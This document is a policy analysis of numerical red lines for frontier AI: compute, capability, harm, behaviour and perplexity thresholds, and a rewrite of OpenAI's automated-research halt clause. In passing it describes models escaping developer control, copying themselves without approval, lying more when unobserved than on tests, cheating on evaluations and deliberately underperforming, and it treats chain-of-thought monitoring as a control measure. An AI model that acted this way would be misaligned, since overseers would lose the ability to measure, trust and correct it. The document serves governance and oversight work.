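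SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. A small laboratory with a huge model is therefore exempt from those duties, and so is a rich company whose model was trained with little compute. Requiring both tests reduces false alarms, but it misses dangerous models when either the developer's revenue or the model's compute is below the threshold.

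*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), argues for regulating companies. They think a model is the wrong unit, because developers now combine several models with other software, and the combination's abilities depend partly on that software and on how much computing power someone uses to run it. A rule that defines models by their training compute may quickly go out of date, and even a regulator with the power to update it may struggle to do so well. Rules about uses can discourage businesses from adopting AI at all, because every hospital or bank that uses a model takes on compliance costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to finance and insurance, where US law often regulates the company because its products change so fast.

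This argument is good for deciding whom a red line should bind, but weaker for deciding when it should trigger a response, because a developer's size doesn't show whether the model it is training is dangerous. A company-size threshold can determine which developers are inspected, but inspectors need another measure to decide when to act. The threshold also misses small teams that adapt powerful models whose weights anyone can download.

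### Capability

A capability threshold measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does. It can cover a small, cheap model that a compute threshold would miss, and exempt a large but harmless one. Magic, a US start-up that builds coding models, set a rare numerical threshold in 2024. It promised to put a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities in place once one of its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Anyone with access to the model could check the score. But programming skill is also a proxy for danger, and a model could be mediocre at programming and still contain detailed knowledge of pathogens.

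The drawback of measuring capability is that the developer learns the result only after most of the training. It can test copies saved partway through, but some abilities appear only after post-training, or once users connect the model to other tools. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before one began producing what the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls groundbreaking results. In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he writes that nobody could predict when such abilities would arrive.

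A ban on releasing dangerous models can rely on a test of the finished model, but a ban on training them can't, because the model already exists by the time the developer knows it is dangerous. By then, someone can steal it, and the developer's own staff may have been using it for weeks.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports an argument by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously with official approval. Their objection is strongest against treating a low score as proof of safety. A high score is better evidence of capability, because a model that breaks into a well-protected test network has shown that it can. A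 capability trigger will therefore tend to miss dangerous models more often than it catches harmless ones, unless the test answers have leaked into the training data.

A legislature can also ban a capability without specifying how to test for it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. Casar said he wanted to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The bill's definition covers many dangers, but existing models already surpass most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others that children can do. A court would have to know which humans and which tasks to use in the comparison.

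### Harm

SB 53 also defines the harm it is meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

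The $1 billion figure is a tenth of Karnofsky's lower damage figure, so the definition covers much more than his tripwires do. It still has gaps. If a model helped thieves take $2 million from each of 1,000 small firms over a year, the losses would total $2 billion but probably wouldn't count as a "single incident".

Victims are easy to count after an incident, but by then it is too late for prevention. Beforehand, a developer has to estimate how likely an incident is, and competent estimates may differ a hundredfold. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by using harm thresholds mainly to define which catastrophic risks large developers must plan for. Developers then have to publish how they assess and reduce those risks.

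Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a much stricter use of nearly the same numbers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft that Anthropic circulated among US lawmakers in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could stop a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its creator's control.

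The word "imminent" narrows this far more than the numbers do. Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to try. That could easily be a foreseeable and material risk under SB 53, yet a judge might reasonably find that no attack was imminent. Before an attack, the government would often know what the model can do but have no evidence that anyone plans to misuse it.

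Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), suggest that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions.

Some invented numbers illustrate their approach. Suppose a society will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone uses a certain model to kill more than 50 people. If 500 people a year would seriously try, each must have less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of succeeding. Experts can then ask how well a model would have to perform on a realistic test before it raised an amateur's chance above that level, and set the capability threshold a little lower. If only 50 people would try, the permitted chance rises to 1 in 50,000 and the threshold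 could be higher. The estimate is still shaky, but experts have to argue about it only once, when they set the threshold.

### Behaviour

A red line can also be based on what an AI system does. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement with several such lines. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

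The words "be able to" make the line cover ability as well as conduct, so a system that could copy itself but never had would still break it. The wording "may copy or improve itself" would have covered only actual behaviour, which a developer can look for in its records but might discover too late.

"Human approval" is harder to define. When demand for a chatbot rises, cloud software routinely starts more copies of the model. An engineer approved this in advance, but nobody approves each copy. Most people would call this harmless, so the red line has to allow some general permissions. Now suppose an engineer tells an AI agent in the evening to make the company's training code faster. By morning the agent has made 400 changes and used the new code to start training a small model. The engineer approved the goal and perhaps the budget, but not the changes, and may not understand most of them.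 Counting this as approval would let a company satisfy the rule with one broad instruction a year, but requiring a separate signature for every change would soon lead the engineer to sign without reading.

A drafter could make a commitment clearer by listing the actions that need a fresh decision, such as starting a training run above a certain size or copying weights to a computer outside the company. The text would also need to state who may decide and what that person must see first. Even then, the person might understand all the paperwork but not the model. This is already a practical concern, since AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models, according to a footnote in Pachocki's essay.

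Some behaviours, such as lying, are easier to count. The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 allows a model to be deployed if it lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. The threshold is very lenient, however, and a model that recognises the test might lie less on it than elsewhere.

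### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. Pachocki first proposed it on 22 November, in the essay on perplexity. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, endorsed it in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and to go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Perplexity would help to define the limits, alongside other evaluations.

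Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a line of computer code consists of four tokens, and that the model gave the tokens that actually appear probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 40 percent. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

−(ln 0.50 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.80 + ln 0.40) / 4 = 3.22 / 4 ≈ 0.80

Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.24. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A better model gives the real tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity, which means that a model crosses a limit by falling below it.

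Pachocki published figures for several OpenAI models. The perplexities in the third column assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
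| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

Perplexity has two advantages. A developer can measure it throughout pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it could stop a run before the model passed the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which compute does not. If a company trains an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, it uses less compute but the model's perplexity stays the same. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a comment quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

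#### Comparing laboratories

The score depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. In the example, the model gave the whole line a probability of 4 percent. Suppose another company's equally good model also gives the line 4 percent, but its software divides the line into two longer tokens. Its log-perplexity is 3.22 divided by 2, or 1.61, twice as high as the first model's. Under a limit of 1.0, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue.

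Dividing by the length of the text would fix this. If the line is 16 bytes long, both models score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories might need this measure when he published a figure for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model. That model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, about the same as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's text. Suleyman called this a special case.

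Choosing a common text is harder. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which it chose because it relies on those figures most. Outsiders can't verify the figures, as the Greek technology publication InfoCom reported, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's code may also be less familiar to other companies' models than to its own, which would make the other models look weaker than they are. Code is also only one subject, and a model specialised in biology might predict it badly and still be dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that code was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI had trained them on.

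A neutral institute could keep a secret collection of code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, and run every company's model on it. This would solve much of the problem, but the institute would need access to unreleased models and would have to keep its collection out of training data.

#### Gains that perplexity misses

Perplexity describes the model after pretraining. Reasoning models get further training in working through a problem in many steps before answering, which can make them far more capable without making them better at predicting the next token of ordinary text. Pachocki lists this as one of the measure's weaknesses.

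OpenAI's own models show how large the omission is. According to thezvi, the published chart has GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at nearly the same level, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit of 0.85 would have permitted both. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that time, and if it did not correct for the change, the chart may understate the improvement in pretraining. A correction would be unlikely to explain most of the mismatch between the chart and the models' capabilities, because so much of the progress in those years came from reasoning. The other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would therefore have to capture much of the improvement, especially if a perplexity limit encouraged companies to put more effort into post-training.

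Evenly spaced limits on log-perplexity could also allow larger and larger jumps in ability. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the minimum is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 would remove a tenth of the error that a model could still avoid, while a fall from 0.68 to 0.66 would remove a quarter.

Although OpenAI's measure is promising, the proposal is also incomplete as a red line. Neither post names a limit, though Pachocki wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating models by the time they reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70. Altman and Brockman want the first condition for going further to be about monitorability, which is whether a developer can reliably follow what its models are doing. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors of chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before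 it answers. So far, the posts don't specify who would judge whether a developer had crossed a limit, what would happen if it had, or who would enforce the rules.

### Amodei's legislative proposals

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed legislation instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of the frontier. These elements use several of the quantities above and one new one.

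An event triggers the risk assessments. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that a company would have to assess safety, alignment and security before it trained a new frontier model or used one internally. This partly avoids the delay in capability tests, because the duty begins before the model exists. It is also easy to check whether a company has written an assessment, though much harder to check whether the assessment is any good. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify such a report so that a determined company couldn't game it.

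Under the testing proposal, the authorities could block a model that posed "unacceptable" risks, which is a broad standard. The fifth element is closer to OpenAI's plan. It would stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. That still requires a measure of capability. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations to perplexity, and thezvi complains that it has not named a specific alternative.

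As a trigger, the speed limit is the most original of the five because it measures time. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future models. Elapsed time is easy to check, and the company knows in advance when the wait will end. The rule also avoids part of the difficulty with human approval, since it delays this use of the new model whether or not somebody has signed off on it.

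But it still depends on definitions. "Significantly more capable" needs a threshold, and "improve" could cover anything from designing a new training method to fixing a typo in the code. The limit is also fairly loose. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day wait about six. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI objected that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The figures partly support his objection, though a delay would leave time to test each model before it helped build the next. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days.

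The essay is also much stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated about a month earlier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that the company would lobby for them, because the only federal bill it had promoted contained none of them. Amodei has said that advocating for such legislation will be one of his priorities. Until Anthropic backs a bill containing the essay's proposals, the October draft is probably better evidence than the essay of what the company would accept in law.

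### Comparing the measures

A red line can use different measures for different parts. Compute and company size work well for deciding who must test and report, because everyone can know early who is covered and a mistake does little damage. Capability is usually better for deciding whether a company may release a model, even though it can only be measured later, and estimates of harm can help set the threshold. Perplexity might become useful for limiting training if developers can agree on a common text to measure it on and add a separate test for reasoning.

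| Measure | Rule or proposal | When the value is known | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in California and New York, 10^24 in MIRI's draft | Before training | The developer; regulators through chip and power records | Efficient models, and gains from tools or longer running time |
| Company size | $500 million in yearly revenue in SB 53 | After the end of each year | Accountants and tax authorities | Rich start-ups without sales, and small teams |
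| Capability | 50 percent on LiveCodeBench at Magic | After most of the training | Anyone with access to the model and the test | Abilities that nobody tested, or that a model hides |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in SB 53 | After the incident; before it, only as an estimate | Investigators afterwards | Losses spread over many incidents |
| Behaviour | No copying or self-improvement without human approval, in the Beijing statement | When the system acts, or in a test | The developer, or inspectors with its records | Conduct that someone approved without understanding it |
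| Perplexity | No limit named yet; OpenAI expects major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 | During pretraining | For now, mostly OpenAI | Gains from reasoning, and skill in subjects outside the test text |
| Waiting time | 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal | In advance | Anyone who knows when training ended and can see how the company uses the model | Danger that remains after the wait |

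## Writing the trigger: a worked example on automated AI research

A red line can also be based on how fast AI is improving. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such a threshold in their safety frameworks, because models that do AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer check the results. OpenAI's threshold is a good one to practise on. It contains several numbers, and OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches it, yet two honest people could easily disagree about whether a model had.

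### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model is "Critical" if it is capable of "fully automated AI R&D", which the framework defines by either of two indicators:

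- The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is that the model causes a "generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This has to continue "sustainably for several months".

At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it classified a new model in *Path to Astra*.

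Almost every important word in the Critical threshold needs a definition:

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "fully automated" | Whether research still counts if people choose some of the experiments |
| "superhuman" | Better than which humans, and at which research tasks |
| "causing" | How much of the improvement must come from the model, rather than from new chips or staff |
| "generational model improvement" | How big a gain makes a generation |
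| "equivalent progress" | What measure makes two gains equivalent |
| "wall-clock time" | Which events start and stop the clock |
| "sustainably" | Whether one slow month restarts the count |
| "several months" | Three, six or some other number |

The choice of start and end dates alone makes a large difference. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. The company previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. It announced o3 later that month and released it in April 2025. The two full releases were about 19 weeks apart, close to the implied figure. But the preview of o1 came only 14 weeks before the announcement of o3 and 31 weeks before its release. A fifth of the 2024 time could therefore be from about three weeks to six.

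The words "fully automated" could also undermine the lagging indicator. Suppose OpenAI's models improve at five times the 2024 pace for a year while its researchers still choose the experiments. The indicator seems to apply, but a company lawyer could argue that research involving people isn't fully automated. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That may well have been true, but progress could speed up fivefold before RSI becomes fully autonomous.

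The word "causing" is already hard to apply in practice. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models improved much faster at predicting text in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. If a future speed-up were fivefold and half of it came from new chips, the framework would give no way to decide whether the model had caused it.

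### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's wording

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's threshold with those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | Generations of models | "aggregate capabilities" of AI | "AI progress" |
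| By how much | Five times | Double | "substantially" |
| Compared with | 2024 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | "historical rates" |
| For how long | "several months" | A year | Not stated |
| Role of AI | The model causes the improvement | AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | The developer has used the model to speed up AI development |

Anthropic defines its main term best. "Double the rate" means two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years make an 81-fold increase, so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its rate of progress.

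Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress. If half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments to run, agents that did all the other work instantly would only double its pace. The warning applies to OpenAI's claim, reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work. That figure is relevant to the High threshold, which concerns how much assistance researchers have, but it is little evidence of whether models are improving three times as fast.

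The weak point in Anthropic's wording is the comparison with how fast AI would have improved without help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so someone has to estimate it, and the estimate becomes harder every year as the last period without such help recedes. OpenAI avoids this problem by using 2024 as its baseline. But Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes *or expects* a doubling, so the company could act before a full year had passed. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a reader could defend almost any answer about whether the threshold had been met.

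### How much progress happens before the trigger

At five times the normal pace, one month brings five months' worth of progress, four more than it otherwise would.

| Pace | Duration | Progress, in months at the normal pace | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times normal | 6 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| Five times normal | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Twice normal | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |

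If "several" means six months, OpenAI could go through six generations, at four weeks each, before it had to stop. Segerie, who helped organise the Global Call, objects to this in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. He estimates that this would amount to roughly three years of progress, although six months at five times the normal pace gives two and a half.

If "several" means three months, OpenAI's threshold allows the same extra progress as Anthropic's, a year's worth. Anterola and colleagues derive this in an appendix. Extra progress is the pace minus one, multiplied by the duration, so (5 − 1) × 3 and (2 − 1) × 12 both give 12 months. They show that the amounts are also equal if capability grows exponentially, because the exponents are the same. But they assume that progress in 2024 was no faster than the average for 2018 to 2024, the period Anthropic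 used in earlier versions of its policy. If 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as that average, five times the 2024 pace is 7.5 times the average.

The equality also depends on a sudden jump from the normal pace to the faster one. Segerie points out that he makes the same assumption. A gradual acceleration is more likely, and it separates the thresholds widely. Suppose the pace rises steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, and then stays there:

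| Threshold | When a company reaches it | Progress since the acceleration began, in months at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the normal progress over the past 12 months | After 8.5 months | 20 months |
| Five times the normal pace for 3 months | After 15 months | 51 months |
| Five times the normal pace for 6 months | After 18 months | 66 months |

Anthropic's threshold takes effect during the acceleration, while the period OpenAI measures starts only when the acceleration is complete. A company whose pace levelled off at four times normal would make four years of progress every year without ever reaching OpenAI's threshold.

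### First repair: a time horizon of two months

Segerie proposes to replace the pace with a level of ability. OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, passed two months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Segerie chose two months because a good researcher working without AI takes about that long to write a paper that will be accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He admits the number is somewhat arbitrary and wants an independent body to measure the time horizon.

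This is far clearer than "superhuman research-scientist agent". But "two months" has two possible meanings. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, which makes two months 334 hours. Two calendar months contain about 1,460 hours. If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, the time left before the halt is:

- Working hours: log₂(334 / 16) × 4 = 4.38 × 4 ≈ 17.5 months
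- Calendar hours: log₂(1,460 / 16) × 4 = 6.51 × 4 ≈ 26 months

Segerie expected to have roughly two years, assuming a doubling every 3.5 months. Starting from 16 hours, that rate gives about 15 months if "two months" means working hours and 23 if it means calendar hours. His forecast therefore fits calendar hours better, but his reason for choosing two months fits working hours, since people don't write papers 24 hours a day. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by writing "334 working hours".

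Measurement is a bigger problem. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the proposed limit of 334 working hours is 21 times higher. In June 2026 METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. If the figure doubles every four months, the model's successors would reach the limit in about 20 months based on the lowest figure, nine months based on the middle one, and five weeks or less based on the highest.

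Even without cheating, the estimates are rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which equals 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR, adds that different conventions for timing the human workers could change a horizon by more than a quarter. He calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years, partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length involve working with other people.

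METR's data also contains few long tasks. A forum post called *How to game the METR plot* found that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, the data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of the tasks that took people between one and two hours, but it failed all the tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down and gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The post suggests that there may have been only six of these longer tasks, mostly hacking contests, and that Anthropic may have been careful about training the model to hack. If so, that caution lowered a number that people were reading as a measure of general ability.

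METR staff replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve, and one commenter got a similar trend with a different method. That is a good defence of the trend, since errors of a factor of two hardly matter when horizons have grown several thousandfold. It is little help for a red line, which depends on the value for one particular model.

A drafter could keep Segerie's idea without extrapolating a horizon from short tasks. An evaluator could commission 30 research projects that each take a skilled person about 334 hours, and count how many the model completes. Having one person do each project once would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's work, which is a small amount for a test that could halt a company's development. The result would still be partly luck, since a model with an even chance on each project would usually complete between 10 and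 20. But if the clause specifies "15 of 30", everyone can agree on whether the model reached it.

### Second repair: five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues also use pace as the measure, and they define its terms. Their threshold is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Segerie had the initial idea for their project, so their proposal is not entirely independent of his own.

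They start from the principle that a common threshold should be one that all three companies have already implicitly accepted. They treat OpenAI's threshold as the least strict, because a model would have to be more advanced to reach it, and they read "several months" as three. Companies can still set stricter limits. This approach makes agreement easier, but it also makes the common threshold as permissive as the weakest company's.

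#### The index

Measuring progress requires a scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal gains. Anterola and colleagues choose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index can keep rising as long as some of its benchmarks remain difficult, and Epoch can add new benchmarks. They considered METR's time horizon but thought it was too close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. Earlier work on the index found that its slope depends little on which benchmarks it includes.

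OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, would be a poor choice for measuring the pace of progress. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects progress on it to appear slower as models near the minimum. A test based on perplexity could therefore show a slowdown just as models were improving faster than ever.

#### The baseline and the test

The baseline, r₀, is the slope of a trend line through past scores, either one company's or those of the best models in the industry. It has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024 or 2018 to 2024. If the period kept moving, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline year after year, and a model might never exceed five times the baseline.

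For a new model with score C₂ and release date t₂, and an earlier model from the same company with score C₁ and date t₁, the pace is:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The company crosses the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5 and the two dates are at least three months apart. If its previous model is more recent than that, the evaluator uses an earlier one.

Anterola and colleagues try this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The previous model, Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so they go back to Opus 4.5, released 134 days before Mythos.

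| | Models | Gain | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| New pace | Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

The new pace is 2.66 times the baseline, well short of the threshold of five. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which isn't comparable with Epoch's public one, and Anterola and colleagues read them off a chart. The baseline also rests on only two models. The conclusion is still fairly safe, because a baseline gain of 14 or 18 points instead of 16 would put the ratio between about 2.4 and 3.

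The same figures are less reassuring when compared with Anthropic's threshold, which corresponds to 12 months of extra progress. The pace of 2.66 was more than double the baseline and produced about seven months of extra progress in 134 days. If that pace had continued, the company would have reached Anthropic's threshold after about 220 days in total, but it could have continued indefinitely without crossing the harmonised threshold.

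#### Weaknesses of the test

The test averages the pace of progress between two releases. Suppose a company works at the normal pace for five months, then at five times that pace for three, and then releases a model. It has made 20 months of progress in eight, an average of 2.5 times the normal pace, so it passes the test despite three months at the forbidden speed. Measuring unreleased models every month would reveal the jump. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but they note that companies don't always publish it.

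The test is also backward-looking, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model existed. Any research the model goes on to speed up will show up only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues think this lag errs in the companies' favour, and see that as a reason for all of them to accept the threshold. But the lag also further delays the trigger, which is a drawback for anyone worried about missing the danger.

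Finally, the wording requires that AI caused the acceleration, but the formula doesn't show whether it did. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models were improving especially fast at research tasks and whether the company had simply bought more chips. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it gives people less time to prepare for attacks on computer networks and other dangers. A drafter who accepts that argument can delete "causing" and avoid a dispute that may be impossible to settle.

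The baseline would still be uncertain. Segerie cites an Epoch estimate of how long pretraining efficiency takes to double, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If efficiency started to double every two months, the pace would be 2.25 times normal against a baseline of 4.5 months and more than seven times normal against one of 14.3 months. He concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error. That is probably too strong for this estimate, because the two ends of the interval differ only by a factor of about three. But a regulator and a company could easily pick different baselines and reach opposite verdicts, so the clause should state the baseline as a number.

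### Measuring conditions

A numerical threshold also needs to specify the test conditions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely. Each test used a different harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used features OpenAI designed for managing the information the model has in view. It would have crossed a red line set at 80 percent only with the second harness.

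Both results are valid, but the standard harness is better for comparing models, while the other better shows what Astra can do when set up well. A test of pace needs the standard harness, because changing the harness between two models can look like progress. If a better harness had added five points to Mythos's score and nothing to Opus 4.5's, the measured pace would have risen from 2.66 to 3.5 times the baseline. The evaluator therefore has to test old and new models the same way, so the company has to keep old models available. A test of ability needs a well-built harness, because a thief or the company's own researchers would use the best one they could get.

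The computing budget matters in the same way. A model may fail a project with $100 of computing power and complete it with $10,000. The number of attempts matters too. A model with a 20 percent chance of completing a project on each attempt has a 67 percent chance of completing it at least once in five independent attempts.

The trigger also has to specify how to score cheated attempts, such as those by GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting them as failures would give a very capable model that cheats on everything a score of zero, while counting them as successes could force a company to halt over a mediocre model that found one loophole. The best answer is probably to close the loophole and repeat the attempt. If the model cheats again, the evaluator can't tell how capable it is, so the commitment should specify in advance whether that uncertainty counts for or against the company. OpenAI's framework sets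 a precedent by allowing the company to use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if the model deliberately underperforms on a test.

### The rewritten clause

The clause below keeps OpenAI's two indicators and its response. It takes the doubling from Anthropic, the index from Anterola and colleagues, and the two-month projects from Segerie's proposal.

> If either condition below is met, the company must halt further development until it has the safeguards listed in Annex A.
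>
> (a) On the first day of any month, the company's best model scores at least 32 points higher on the 2027 edition of the Index than its best model of twelve months earlier. The Evaluator tests both models with the same harness, tools and computing budget.
>
> (b) In a quarterly test, any of the company's models completes 15 or more of the Evaluator's 30 research projects. Each project took a skilled researcher at least 334 working hours. The model has one attempt at each project, with a computing budget of $50,000 per attempt and the best harness available to the company.
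>
> Both conditions cover models that the company has not released. The cause of an improvement is irrelevant. If a model cheats, the Evaluator closes the loophole and repeats the attempt. If it cheats again, the attempt counts as a success.

The 32 points are twice a baseline of 16 points a year, roughly the rate Anterola and colleagues calculated for Anthropic. A clause for OpenAI would need a baseline calculated from OpenAI's own models, using the same edition of the index.

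A company meets condition (a) sooner when its progress is faster. If it jumps to twice the normal pace after a period at that normal pace, it meets the condition in 12 months. It takes six months at three times the normal pace, four months at four times, and three months at five times. After a normal period, the condition therefore covers every case that the harmonised threshold would, as well as the company that levels off at four times the normal pace.

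Mythos would not have triggered it. Anthropic's best model in early April 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 138 points, so the gain over the following year was 23 points. Another eight months of progress at the pace between Opus 4.5 and Mythos would have triggered it, because that pace adds almost 44 points a year.

The clause has drawbacks. A company that doubled its progress just by buying chips would have to halt, which many people would call a false alarm. The 30 projects must be self-contained enough to grade, so a model could pass them and still be poor at research that depends on colleagues. Some of the numbers, such as the $50,000, are placeholders that an expert would want to change. But people can now argue about each number before anyone signs, which is much harder with a phrase like "sustainably for several months".

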